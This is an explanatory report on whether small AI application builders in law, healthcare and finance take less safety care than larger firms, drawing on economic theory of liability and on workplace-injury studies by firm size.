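# Does firm size predict safety practice among small builders of AI applications?

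## Who the small builders are and what counts as safety practice

Many of the AI products that lawyers, clinics and financial advisers use at work come from companies with a handful of employees. Few of these companies train their own AI model. Most pay a larger firm like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and build software around it for one professional task, such as drafting a visa petition or taking a patient's history.

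Researchers have asked for decades whether small firms take less care than large ones, mostly in workplace safety and more recently in handling personal data. Buyers, insurers and regulators now have to decide whether a three-person company building AI products should meet the same standard as a company of three thousand. Direct data on small AI companies is scarce, so much of the answer has to come from the older fields, with some judgment about how closely they resemble AI development.

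A micro-startup is a young company with fewer than ten staff. An application builder makes a product on top of an AI model that another company, the model provider, trained. This report is about firms that are both. Mecha Health, with four employees, is a micro-startup but not an application builder, because it trains its own models for reading X-rays. Legora, a Swedish maker of software for law firms, is an application builder but has 400 employees.

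Small builders are common, at least among companies with professional investors. In May, Y Combinator (2026), a Californian firm that funds very early-stage startups, listed 52 of its legal companies with their headcounts. Of the first 41 active ones on the list, 24 had fewer than ten employees. The list leaves out companies that never sought or won investment, which are probably even smaller.

### From model provider to client or patient

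A model provider sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. The IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, gives the example of a PDF reader with a button for summarising documents. The lawyer sees the PDF software's brand, but another company's model most likely writes the summary. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly deals with one company that, according to the IARDC, controls both the model and the hosting. An application builder is a second company that also handles the data, writes the model's instructions and decides how the results look on screen. Impink, Sako and Seamans (2024) point out in *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* that startups accept this dependence because training a large model from scratch costs too much.

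Parley, an example from law, has three employees and sells software to immigration lawyers, who it says spend more than 20 hours on each work visa or green card application. The lawyer supplies the client's documents, and the software reads them, drafts the supporting letters and assembles the exhibits. The lawyer then checks the result and files it. Stanford CodeX's *Parley*, an entry in a university index of legal technology, lists the company's total funding as $500,000, which is far too little to train a large model, so Parley almost certainly rents one. If the draft misstates a client's work history and the lawyer misses it, the client may lose the visa.

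FutureClinic, a four-person company in New York, builds a product whose mistakes could harm patients more directly. On a list of health companies that Y Combinator (2026) published in October, FutureClinic describes an AI assistant that interviews the patient by chat or voice, narrows down the likely diagnoses and suggests treatment. Licensed doctors read its summary of the case and decide what to do. The doctor may never hear the patient's own words, and so may never learn of a symptom that the assistant failed to ask about. Other small healthcare builders stick to administration, where mistakes usually waste money or time. Paratus Health, for example, uses AI agents to handle intake and paperwork for outpatient clinics, according to The Stanford Daily's interview with its two student founders, *Stanford founders' YC-backed startup automates clinic operations with AI voice agents* (2025).

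The finance example is more mundane. Y Combinator's *Winford AI* lists a team of two founders, a former private credit investor and a former software engineer. Their meeting assistant takes notes for financial advisers, produces client reports and connects to the software advisers already use, according to The American Bazaar. It gives no advice, but a note that wrongly records how much risk a client will accept can affect the advice the client gets a year later.

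In each case the buyer is a law firm, clinic, bank or adviser that uses the product on its own clients or patients. Those clients may know little about the companies behind the product, though Fragomen, an immigration law firm, tells clients in its *AI Transparency Statement* (2026) that it uses outside models alongside its own. A product can also depend on several suppliers. In its *Trust Center*, the legal-software company OurFirm lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as possible sources of the model, plus Amazon for hosting and smaller firms for reading scanned text and searching the web. A fault at any of them can reach the client through a product that carries a single brand name.

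Some builders provide a professional service themselves instead of selling their tools to professionals. In spring 2025 the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI guides businesses through small claims for unpaid debts. Garfield has around 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. That puts it just above the threshold for a micro firm. The SRA authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, in February 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*).

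Existing law already covers much of this chain, whatever the size of the builder:

- In healthcare, American privacy law (HIPAA) binds clinics and the vendors that handle patient records for them, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates much of the software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device.
- In law, lawyers owe clients competence and confidentiality and must supervise the help they use, while consumer protection law forbids builders to mislead buyers about what a product can do.
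- In finance, conduct rules require advisers to act in the client's interest, keep records and answer for work that they hand to suppliers.

Most of these duties fall first on the professional customer. A small builder often meets them second-hand, as terms in a sales contract.

### Three measures of size

Headcount is the usual measure of firm size and the one most directly tied to care, since somebody has to test the product and respond when it fails. Revenue indicates what a company can afford, including what it could pay to someone it harmed. The number of people reached determines how much harm one mistake can do. The three roughly rise together for a bakery or a building firm, but they need not for software, and AI tools have weakened the connection further.

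Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee* (2026) features Ben Broca, who runs a company alone in Sausalito, California. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that the company gained 10,000 paying customers within months of its launch, is expected to make $10 million in revenue this year, and has raised $30 million from investors. Although it has only one worker, it would not qualify as a microenterprise under the European Union's definition, which requires fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Some AI laws attach duties at a given headcount or turnover, so the choice of measure can determine which companies have to comply.

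Tiny companies with huge audiences existed before AI could write code. WhatsApp had 55 founders and employees and 450 million monthly users when Facebook bought it, according to PYMNTS's *The Weekender*, or about eight million users per person. More kinds of company can now work this way. Cloud hosting had already removed the need to own servers. A builder now also rents the AI model and pays by use, and AI tools do part of the work of programmers, testers and support staff. Broca's tools answer customers, help to write and fix code, sign up new users and process refunds. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, that companies less than a year old used to average seven to nine staff, and that the average had already fallen to three or four by two or three years ago.

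Selling to professionals extends a small company's reach further, because one contract brings in all of a customer's clients. Kalinda, with two employees, reports that it has processed 600,000 pages of medical, financial and other records for class-action lawyers. Dodo, with six, handles scheduling, prescription refills and intake for hundreds of clinics and reports millions of interactions a year. These figures come from the companies' own advertising and could be too high. Even if the true figures were a tenth as large, few older industries would match the number of people affected per employee.

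Nolan notes that industries with complex compliance requirements are harder to enter alone because they need human oversight at too many points. This may keep some of the smallest teams out of medicine and finance, though clearly not all of them.

### What counts as safety practice

Safety practice means what a firm does to prevent harm. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, defines many dimensions of responsible AI, from privacy to human oversight, and gives an example of each. Six practices matter most for application builders in law, healthcare and finance.

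| Practice | What the builder does | What an outsider could ask to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Works out who could come to harm, and how, before building | A dated list of hazards and the design decisions that answer them |
| Testing before release | Sets targets for accuracy and limits for failure, then checks the product against them | Test cases and scores for each version |
| Data protection | Limits which people and suppliers see client records, and for how long | Supplier list, access logs, contract terms on data use |
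| Human review | Puts a qualified person between the output and the client, with time and power to reject it | How often reviewers change or refuse the output |
| Incident response | Watches for failures, decides who acts on them and tells customers | Incident log, with times of discovery and notice |
| Telling users about limits | States what the product cannot do and where it tends to go wrong | The wording on the screen and in the contract |

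In principle, none of this needs a large staff, but several items are hard for one or two people because they require somebody to be awake, or somebody other than the author to check the work. Maor Shlomo, who built Base44, a tool for making software by describing it to a chatbot, at first had nobody to watch the servers overnight. Nolan reports that Shlomo set an alarm for every two to three hours, and so caught within 10 minutes a night-time failure that could have lasted six hours. This counts as incident response, but few people could keep it up for long.

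Test results can also become outdated when a builder changes models. Broca was losing money on many customers because of its bills for Anthropic's Claude, so it switched to a free Chinese model. A builder can make such a change in an afternoon, and the product may then behave differently on cases that an earlier test covered. A careful firm would run its tests again, but customers would have trouble telling whether it had.

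Safety practice is hard to measure because documents are easier to check than habits. Parley offers customers a SOC 2 report, an auditor's report on a service company's security controls, and describes its product as one that keeps attorneys in control. The report is evidence about access controls and similar matters, but not about how often the software invents a fact in a support letter. Contracts are another partial sign of safety practice. Impink and colleagues cite earlier rounds of a survey of AI startups in which 83% trained models on their customers' data, and only 45% of those using customer data had legal contracts specifying its use.

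### Practice, outcome and reported outcome

A safety outcome is harm that occurs, such as a refused visa, a missed diagnosis or a leaked file. A reported outcome is harm that someone notices and records where others can find it. Good practice should reduce harm, but it can easily increase reported harm, because a firm that looks for failures finds more of them.

The relation is simple enough to write down. If a product has N uses, a share h of them cause harm, somebody detects a share d of the harms, and a share r of the detected harms gets reported, then

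reports = N × h × d × r.

Suppose a large builder's application is used a million times and one use in 10,000 does harm, for 100 harms in total. If the builder detects 40% of them and reports half of those, the public record holds 20 cases. A small builder's application is used 100,000 times and three uses in 10,000 do harm, for 30 harms. If that builder detects one in ten and reports a third of those, the record holds one case. Per use, the small builder looks twice as safe in the public record but does three times as much harm. These numbers are invented but plausible.

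Small firms may therefore generate few reports because they do little harm, either because they have few users or because a professional catches the errors, or because nobody is looking for harm. The second explanation is a serious possibility because of how the supply chain is structured. A lawyer who spots a wrong date in a draft corrects it without reporting it, and when a lawyer misses it, the complaint is about the lawyer.

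Public incident databases do not settle the question. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An automated OECD monitor of news sources found 435 in January 2026 alone. Much of the difference comes from how they search. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, and an error in a four-person company's clinic software is rarely highly visible.

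Asking firms directly can also mislead, because a company that monitors nothing can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, 87% reported none and 5% did not know.

### What it would mean for size to predict practice

In the plainest sense, size predicts practice if small builders, on average, do less of what the table describes than large ones. That difference is the size gap. The harder matter is whether the gap survives a comparison of like with like, and a researcher with good data would estimate something of this form:

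practice = a + b × log(headcount) + sector + customers + age + error.

Here b is the part of the gap attributed to size after accounting for the other terms. The logarithm reflects a guess that going from 3 staff to 30 makes more difference than going from 1,003 to 1,030.

An insurer deciding which builders to examine first can use the raw gap, whatever its cause. A legislator needs the adjusted gap, because if the cause is firms' age rather than their size, a rule based on headcount will target the wrong firms. Age and size are hard to separate in this population. Among the 41 legal companies on the Y Combinator list, 19 of the 25 that joined in 2024 or later had fewer than ten staff, compared with 5 of the 16 that joined earlier.

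Customers are harder to control for. Clicks Health, with eight employees, advertises SOC 2 and HIPAA compliance, most likely because hospitals and billing companies will not buy without them. So a small builder with demanding customers may have better safeguards than a larger one that sells to solo practitioners. But size also affects which customers a builder can win. If tiny firms mostly sell to buyers who ask few questions, adjusting for the customer removes part of the effect of size on safety practice, and b will be too small.

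*Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) compared the revenue of startups with one founder and with several, using data from the payments company Stripe. After two years, the top tenth of multi-founder companies had 53% more revenue than the top tenth of solo ones, and a gap remained after accounting for investment. Among the top 1% of companies without outside investors, the gap was 5%. A size gap in safety practice could be just as uneven, large among ordinary firms and almost absent among the best.

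The big surveys can't yet be used to compare safety practice among small builders of different sizes. Stanford HAI breaks down spending on responsible AI by company revenue, but its smallest category covers all companies under $1 billion.

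## Economic reasons why size might or might not matter

There is so little data on AI builders by size that a first guess has to come from theory. Suppose a builder's product has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million harm, for example through a flaw that gets the same fact wrong in hundreds of visa petitions. Proper testing would cost $50,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $100,000 a year to $20,000, so society would gain $80,000 from $50,000 of testing. A firm that always paid for the harm it caused would buy the testing. Small firms might not buy it, for four reasons.

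### Fixed costs

Some safety work costs the same however many people use the product. *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004), a study of small-business exemptions in American regulation, splits the cost of following a rule into a fixed part and a part that grows with firm size. The costs of reading the rule, designing a form and training somebody to use it are mostly fixed. A jewellery company with 90 employees told Congress that it spent $4,000 revising its application form and job descriptions after the Americans with Disabilities Act, or about $44 per employee. A nine-person firm doing the same work would pay about $444 per employee. Large firms can also hire a specialist, while the owner of a small firm often does the paperwork.

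The benefits of a rule, unlike its costs, grow almost entirely with size. If a rule has a fixed cost F, costs a further a per client and prevents harm worth b per client, then it is worth applying only to firms with more than

F / (b − a)

clients. Suppose the product in the example has 100,000 clients, so that testing prevents 80 cents of expected harm for each, and suppose the $50,000 is entirely fixed. The break-even point is then 62,500 clients. A builder with 10,000 clients would be spending $50,000 to prevent $8,000 of harm, and society would be better off if it didn't.

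So the fixed-cost argument is an excuse for a small firm's weaker safety practice as well as an explanation of it. But size in this argument means the number of clients. Dodo has only six employees, but it serves hundreds of clinics, so it is not small in that sense. Its problem would be finding the money and staff time.

Most of the studies Bradford reviews find that compliance costs more per unit in small firms. Crain and Hopkins, for example, estimated that all federal regulation in 2000 cost firms with fewer than 20 staff $6,975 per employee, 60% more than it cost larger firms. Many such figures come from the firms themselves, which have a political incentive to exaggerate. However, a 1986 study of pollution control by Brock and Evans found no substantial economies of scale, though they suspected that formal and informal exemptions for small firms had hidden any.

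### A lower chance of detection

An agency with few inspectors covers more people per visit by inspecting large firms. Bradford cites the law professor Richard Pierce, who says agencies devote a disproportionate share of their enforcement resources to larger firms. Few agencies routinely visit software companies of any size, so lawsuits and complaints probably matter more to AI builders than inspections.

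The incentive works the same way in either case. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* describes how firms escape liability when a claim would cost more to bring than it would recover, or when a legal time limit runs out. A firm that expects to pay for only half of its harms will value every precaution at half its worth. In the example, testing would save such a firm $40,000 a year, which is less than testing costs, so the firm would skip it even if it had a billion dollars. It would test only if it expected to pay for at least 62.5% of its harms.

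It is less clear whether small builders escape liability more often than large ones. They might, because their victims may never have heard of them and lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) adds that people who turn to AI because they cannot afford a lawyer are badly placed to sue when it fails them. But that also applies to users of large consumer products, and it applies less to a law firm that bought its software from a three-person company.

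### Limited assets

A firm cannot pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows formally that this limit reduces care. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The socially optimal level of care x minimises x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and L the loss. A risk-neutral firm with assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore takes too little care, and if y is low enough it takes none.

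In the example, the firm weighs the $50,000 cost of testing against the fall in its own expected payments:

| Firm's assets | Expected payment without testing | Expected payment with testing | Saving | Does it test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 1% × $1m = $10,000 | 0.2% × $1m = $2,000 | $8,000 | No |
| $6.25 million | $62,500 | $12,500 | $50,000 | Indifferent |
| $10 million or more | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | Yes |

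The saving is 0.8% of what the firm stands to lose, up to the full $10 million. Testing saves more than its $50,000 cost when the firm's assets exceed $6.25 million. A company with $500,000, all of Parley's listed funding, would save $4,000. One with $30 million, the amount Ben Broca's one-person company has raised, would save the full $80,000.

The example ignores the fact that money spent on testing is no longer there for a victim to claim. Shavell thought this effect unimportant, and here it only lowers the threshold to about $6.24 million. The example also assumes strict liability, under which the firm must pay for every harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing even if harm follows, so testing removes the whole 1% risk of paying and the threshold drops to $5 million. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a careless firm can often avoid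 paying if the accident would have happened anyway. That defence covers the 0.2% risk that remains even with testing, which puts the threshold back at $6.25 million.

The theory predicts a sharper effect for precautions that limit the damage without making an accident less likely. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) compares a ship's navigation equipment, which prevents wrecks, with its lifeboats, which only reduce the deaths. Suppose a builder with $1 million stores client records whose theft would do $10 million of harm. Deleting half of them would cut the harm to $5 million, but a theft would still bankrupt the builder, so the deletion would save it no money. The builder has a financial reason to delete records only if it can cheaply get the harm below $1 million.

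Limited assets can also lead a firm to take too much precaution. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, note that a firm at risk of insolvency may overspend on preventing accidents, partly because money it has already spent cannot be used to compensate a victim. A builder might, for example, hold far too much data but guard it unusually well.

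*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the basic effect, and it treats compulsory insurance as the standard correction. For AI legal services, Amir and colleagues call the problem acute, because early-stage companies with limited funds can serve thousands of users at low cost. They also found broad waivers of liability in the terms of several such services. A contract that caps damages at, say, a year's fees gives a rich company the incentives of a poor one, so waivers may narrow the gap between small and large firms by making large firms less careful.

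### Less reputation to lose

A well-known company that harms a client can lose sales across its whole business, while a little-known one has fewer sales to lose and can close, rename itself and start again. In the example, suppose that the harm always becomes public and would destroy future profits worth R on top of the firm's assets. The firm with $1 million then tests if 0.008 × ($1 million + R) exceeds $50,000, that is, if R exceeds $5.25 million.

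Many startups have a lot of future value to lose, at least in the eyes of their founders. A company with $1 million in the bank may be valued at $20 million, and bankruptcy would wipe out all of it, while a large company with twenty products might lose only one of them. So the argument that small firms have less reputation to protect applies best to companies that expect little future, such as one with three months of cash left and no new investor. Those companies tend to be small and young.

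A firm's reputation also depends on customers finding out about its errors. Amir and colleagues compare AI legal services to the market for used cars, where sellers have little reason to offer quality that buyers cannot check. If nobody can see the error rate, a well-known firm has little more reason to lower it than an unknown one.

### Reasons to expect no gap

Owners of very small firms see nearly everything that happens in them. In a two-person company, the person who wrote the model's instructions also reads the complaints and personally bears the loss if a customer leaves. In a large company, an engineer who skips a test may have moved to another team by the time the omission causes a problem. But the small firm's advantage depends on the owner's judgment, because nobody else is there to notice what the owner has missed.

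A few large customers can have the same effect as a regulator. Suppose a hospital group will not sign a $100,000 contract without evidence of testing. Spending $50,000 on testing then pays for itself, whatever the builder's assets or chance of detection. This works only if the customer asks for test results rather than accepting a SOC 2 report.

Small and large builders also rent the same models, and much of the safety work may already be in them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that sells access to several competing firms. Both sides can pay for safety training, which Tsoy measures by the number of training examples. The firm's total protection is

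k + n^ρ,

where k is the number of examples the firm collects, n the number the provider collects, and ρ a figure between 0 and 1 for how well the provider's examples transfer to the firm's task. If ρ is 0.5, it takes 10,000 of the provider's examples to match 100 of the firm's own.

In Tsoy's model, all firms are identical, and each adds its own protection to the provider's until it reaches a target level. When the provider does more, firms do less, but total protection never falls. If the provider serves enough firms, it may supply so much protection that they add none. The target rises with the size of the market. The logic should extend to firms of different sizes. Suppose a small builder wants 80 units of protection, a large one wants 300, and the provider supplies 100. The small builder does no safety work and gets 100 units, more than it would have chosen alone. The large one adds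 200. A survey of safety practice would find 200 units of work at the large firm and none at the small one, although the large firm's product has only three times as much protection.

The provider may still do too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the value it creates for the firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds in a similar model that a weak safety rule on the firms adapting the AI, with none on its creator, can make the product less safe. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs and competition.

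Providers also do not take on the professional risk. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI's terms forbid tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Anthropic requires human oversight and disclosure of AI for legal and financial uses when the output reaches consumers. The requirement does not cover dealings between businesses, so a tool sold to law firms would usually be exempt.

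Finally, size can make safety harder. A founder can fix a dangerous fault in an afternoon, while a large company may need three teams to agree on who is responsible for it. More staff also means more ways in for an attacker. If each employee has a 1% chance per year of giving away a password, a five-person firm has about a 5% chance of at least one such lapse and a 300-person firm about 95%. Large firms may therefore need more safety practice to be as safe as small ones.

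### Telling the explanations apart

All four arguments for a gap imply that small builders do less safety work on average, but they differ on where the gap should appear and what would close it.

| Explanation | Where small builders should fall short | What should narrow the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed costs | Work that costs the same for ten clients as for ten thousand, such as learning the rules, but not work done client by client | More clients, or buying the work ready-made |
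| Low chance of detection | Care against small and large harms alike | More inspections, or fines high enough to make up for their rarity |
| Limited assets | Costly care against harms too big for the firm to pay for, and measures that only limit damage | New funding, even with the same staff |
| Less reputation | Failures that customers would hear about, especially in companies with little future | Repeat customers and published test results |
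| Provider safeguards | The builder's own testing, with a smaller gap or none in the failures that the provider trains against | Better safeguards from the provider |

Comparing harms of different sizes can help show whether small builders are careless because they have limited assets or because they are unlikely to be caught. A company with $1 million can pay for a $100,000 mistake in full, so it should guard against that mistake as well as a large company would. If small builders with that much money are as careless about $100,000 mistakes as about mistakes they could not pay for, limited assets cannot be the reason. Higher fines would also help distinguish the two explanations, because doubling a fine should make a rarely inspected company with plenty of money more careful, but not a company that the old fine would already have bankrupted.

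Funding rounds are close to a natural experiment. When a three-person builder raises $20 million, its assets jump while its staff and clients stay the same for a while. The limited-assets argument predicts better testing soon afterwards, particularly against rare and expensive failures. The fixed-cost argument predicts little change until the builder gains more clients, unless a lack of cash was what had prevented testing. The test is imperfect because new investors may also insist on better practice.

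Precautions that cost almost nothing may be the most useful for telling these explanations apart. Even the company with $1 million would spend up to $8,000 a year to prevent the harm in the example, enough for 80 hours of a founder's time at $100 an hour. Limited assets therefore predict no gap between small and large firms in precautions such as turning on two-step login or deleting a departed contractor's account. Rare detection and a weak reputation also predict almost no gap, unless the expected loss is close to zero. If small builders neglect these precautions too, the most likely reason is that nobody there knew about them or had time to find out, which is a fixed cost of information.

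## Workplace injury and inspection records by firm size

The longest record for checking these explanations comes from factories, building sites and farms, and small employers usually look worse in it. In Ontario's construction industry in 2017, firms with fewer than five workers had 10.3 claims for time lost to traumatic injury per 1,000 full-time staff, against 4.1 at firms with 50 or more, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Weaker OHS procedures, policies explain small employers' higher injury risks* (2021). But figures like these mix several things together, including different meanings of "small".

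### Small sites and small firms

Most injury statistics count the people at one site, so an eight-person depot owned by a company of 3,000 goes into the same group as an eight-person family business. Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, separated the two. They took 17,481 deaths that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, investigated between 1992 and 2001. They left out assaults and highway crashes, which OSHA generally doesn't investigate. They then worked out a death rate for each combination of site size and firm size. These are some of the results for manufacturing, in deaths per 100,000 workers:

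| Workers in the whole firm | Sites with 1–19 workers | Sites with 20–49 | Sites with 50–99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 or more | 8.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 500–999 | 21.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 250–499 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 100–249 | 22.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 50–99 | 24.3 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 20–49 | 21.7 | 2.3 | – |
| 1–19 | 3.4 | – | – |

In any firm with several sites, the smallest sites had by far the highest death rates. Mendeloff told Safety+Health's *Safety at small businesses* that the team had expected small single-site firms to be similarly deadly, but did not find this. A site with fewer than 20 workers had a death rate of 3.4 if it was the whole firm and 21.7 if it belonged to a slightly larger firm.

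Among single-site firms, the rate varied little with size below 1,000 workers. It was 3.4 for firms with fewer than 20 workers, 3.0 for those with 500 to 999, and 1.1 for those with 1,000 or more. The full report, *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk*, concludes that firm size has little effect on risk once site size is held constant.

Mendeloff suggested to Insurance Journal (2006) that a small independent firm could be safer than a small branch because an owner on the premises may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager would. This matches the theoretical argument that owners of tiny firms see nearly everything, but it remains a guess because the data don't record who was on site.

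A sixfold jump between neighbouring cells is also a reason to suspect the data. The deaths come from OSHA's files and the headcounts from the Census Bureau. If investigators sometimes recorded a ten-person crew from a 40-person firm as a ten-person site, the rate would be too high in the cells that look worst, since few firms of 40 have a separate site of ten. The 3.4 for small independent firms would also be a little too low if any of their deaths were counted in the wrong cell.

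Mendeloff and colleagues also found that most of the deaths involved a serious breach of OSHA's rules, and that the proportion was similar at sites of every size. They infer that poorer compliance explains most of the extra deaths at small sites. But the proportions would also be similar if small sites did more dangerous work and broke the rules no more often.

If the pattern holds outside manufacturing, a three-person AI builder whose founders do the work themselves resembles the independent firm in the bottom row. A five-person AI team in a company of 200, with a manager in another city who has never used the product, is more like the small branch of a medium-sized firm.

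### The Canadian survey

Death rates are weak evidence of what the firms were doing differently. In 2015, Cameron Mustard and two colleagues at the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research centre, surveyed 1,835 workers in Ontario and British Columbia about both injuries and safety practices. They published the results in *Understanding Small Enterprises* (2018), a volume of conference papers from NIOSH, the US government's workplace-safety research institute. The comparison by size uses 505 people in firms with 5 to 19 staff and about 520 in firms with more than 500.

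Each person answered 27 questions. Nine were about hazards such as heavy lifting, noise and chemicals. Seven were about the employer's safety policies, such as whether it trained new staff and looked into accidents quickly. The rest were about whether workers knew their rights and felt able to speak up. Anyone who disagreed with even one policy statement went into the "inadequate" group.

In the small firms, 18.4% of workers reported a work-related injury or illness in the previous 12 months, compared with 12.7% in the large ones. Workers in small firms were therefore 44% more likely to report one (95% confidence interval 8% to 93%). Adjusting for age, gender and industry lowered this figure only slightly, to 39%. Adjusting for inadequate policies as well lowered it to 12%, with an interval from 16% less likely to 48% more likely.

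The survey was too small to tell a 12% difference from zero, though the Institute for Work & Health describes this as no remaining difference. When the researchers adjusted for policies, awareness of rights and ability to speak up together, a 22% difference remained, also not statistically significant.

The breakdown behind these figures is more informative than the adjusted numbers:

| Worker's situation | Share of small-firm workers | Share of large-firm workers | Injured, small firms | Injured, large firms |
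| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hazards, adequate policies | 24.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| No hazards, inadequate policies | 18.2% | 15.5% | 14.9% | 9.7% |
| Hazards, adequate policies | 23.2% | 23.0% | 16.4% | 14.8% |
| Hazards, inadequate policies | 33.7% | 17.8% | 31.2% | 31.1% |

In the first and last rows, the risk to workers in small and large firms differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. If being small were dangerous in itself, those rows should show a gap. The second row does show a gap, but it is based on 92 people in small firms and 80 in large ones.

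The measure of weak policies used in the adjustment also included exposure to hazards, so the adjustment removed the effect of both. The table can be used to separate the two effects roughly. If small firms kept their own injury rate in each row but had the same share of workers in each row as large firms, their overall rate would fall from 18.4% to 14.0%, closing about three-quarters of the gap with large firms. Raising only their policies to the large-firm standard would lower the rate to about 16.4%, while reducing only their hazards to the large-firm level would lower it to about 15.9%.

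Better policies would help, but the heavier and noisier work in small firms accounts for at least as much of the gap as policies do. Some of that difference also reflects safety practice, since a firm can buy a hoist, and some comes from the kind of work small firms do.

Mustard and colleagues point out that people who have been hurt may judge their employer's policies more harshly, which would make policies look more important than they are. The response rate was also low. Nobody in the sample worked at a firm with fewer than five staff, so the result doesn't cover two-founder companies.

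### What small firms do and leave undone

*Safety activities in small businesses* (Sinclair and Cunningham, 2014) measures safety practice more directly, using 2002 telephone interviews with the owners or operators of 722 American firms with fewer than 250 staff. Respondents said whether they sent employees to safety training, attended training themselves, covered safety when new staff started, checked the workplace periodically, kept written rules and ran a safety committee. Firms with fewer than 10 staff did 2.0 of these six things on average, those with 10 to 19 did 2.9, and larger ones did 3.4.

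The researchers then estimated an equation much like the one in the first section, using several predictors together to explain the number of activities. The coefficients are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.28 on firm size means that a firm one standard deviation larger does 0.28 standard deviations more activities.

| Predictor | Standardised coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Number of employees | 0.28 |
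| OSHA inspection in the last five years | 0.27 |
| Injury rate of the industry | 0.19 |
| Owner's own view that the industry is dangerous | 0.12 |

Size and a recent inspection therefore predicted safety practice better than the danger of the work did. But all the predictors together, including the owner's age, education and experience, explained only 27% of the variation between small firms, so an insurer that set its terms by headcount would often be wrong about individual firms.

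The size gap in this survey is also partly a result of which practices it lists. Sinclair and Cunningham themselves doubt that anyone could credibly recommend a safety committee to a firm with fewer than five staff. A firm with 100 employees is also more likely to have sent at least one person on a course, because it has more people to send. Surveys of AI companies that ask about ethics boards or a named head of safety will have the same problem.

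The inspection result calls for caution for a different reason. Nearly 35% of owners said OSHA or its state equivalent had inspected them in the last five years, when normal inspection rates would imply less than 10%. Some were probably thinking of a visit from another official. OSHA also chooses to inspect the more dangerous firms within an industry, and these have more reason to take precautions whether or not they are inspected.

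Sims (2008), in *Hazard Abatement as a Function of Firm Size*, analysed a 1983 survey of members of the same small-business federation. Larger firms did more to control hazards, as expected. According to Sinclair and Cunningham, though, size no longer mattered once Sims accounted for factors such as a designated safety person, a production foreman and a manager who took safety seriously. As in Canada, much of the apparent effect of size came from arrangements that are more common in larger firms. Some of those arrangements are hard for the smallest firms to copy, since a firm of four can hardly appoint a safety officer, even if its manager takes safety seriously.

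The most recent large survey, *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises* from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, covers 41,458 workplaces with at least five staff in 30 countries in 2024. In the EU, 76% carried out regular risk assessments. The share ranged from 46% in Luxembourg to 95% in Spain, so national law and custom evidently matter a great deal. Larger workplaces were more likely to carry out assessments, but the report gives no percentages by size. EU-OSHA provides those through the interactive tool described in *Explore workplace risks in Europe*.

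Among workplaces that skipped risk assessments, about 80% said they already knew the hazards and 78% said they had no major problems. The smallest were less likely than larger ones to say the procedure was too burdensome. This doesn't fit well with a simple fixed-cost explanation, in which small firms know what they should do but can't afford it. EU-OSHA leaves open whether the smallest workplaces have fewer problems or notice fewer of them.

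### Injuries that nobody reports

The survey paper *Small business owners' health and safety intentions* reports that non-fatal injury rates in the United States in 2003 were highest in businesses with 50 to 249 employees, while the RAND study found the highest death rates at the smallest sites. Underreporting at small sites may explain the difference, since a sprained wrist is easier to leave out of a log than a death.

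Johnson, Levine and Toffel, in an appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), review research showing that smaller employers are less likely to report injuries to OSHA, and that all employers are less likely to report minor injuries than serious ones. In the earlier formula, r, the share of known harms that reach the record, is therefore lower for small firms and for minor harms. Comparisons of recorded minor injuries are biased in favour of small firms, and this bias shrinks as the injuries get more serious.

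Large firms also under-report injuries. In congressional testimony on workplace inspections (2012), Levine said that OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, and that very big factories then reported more than twice their previous injury rates. At least part of that increase presumably came from more complete reporting.

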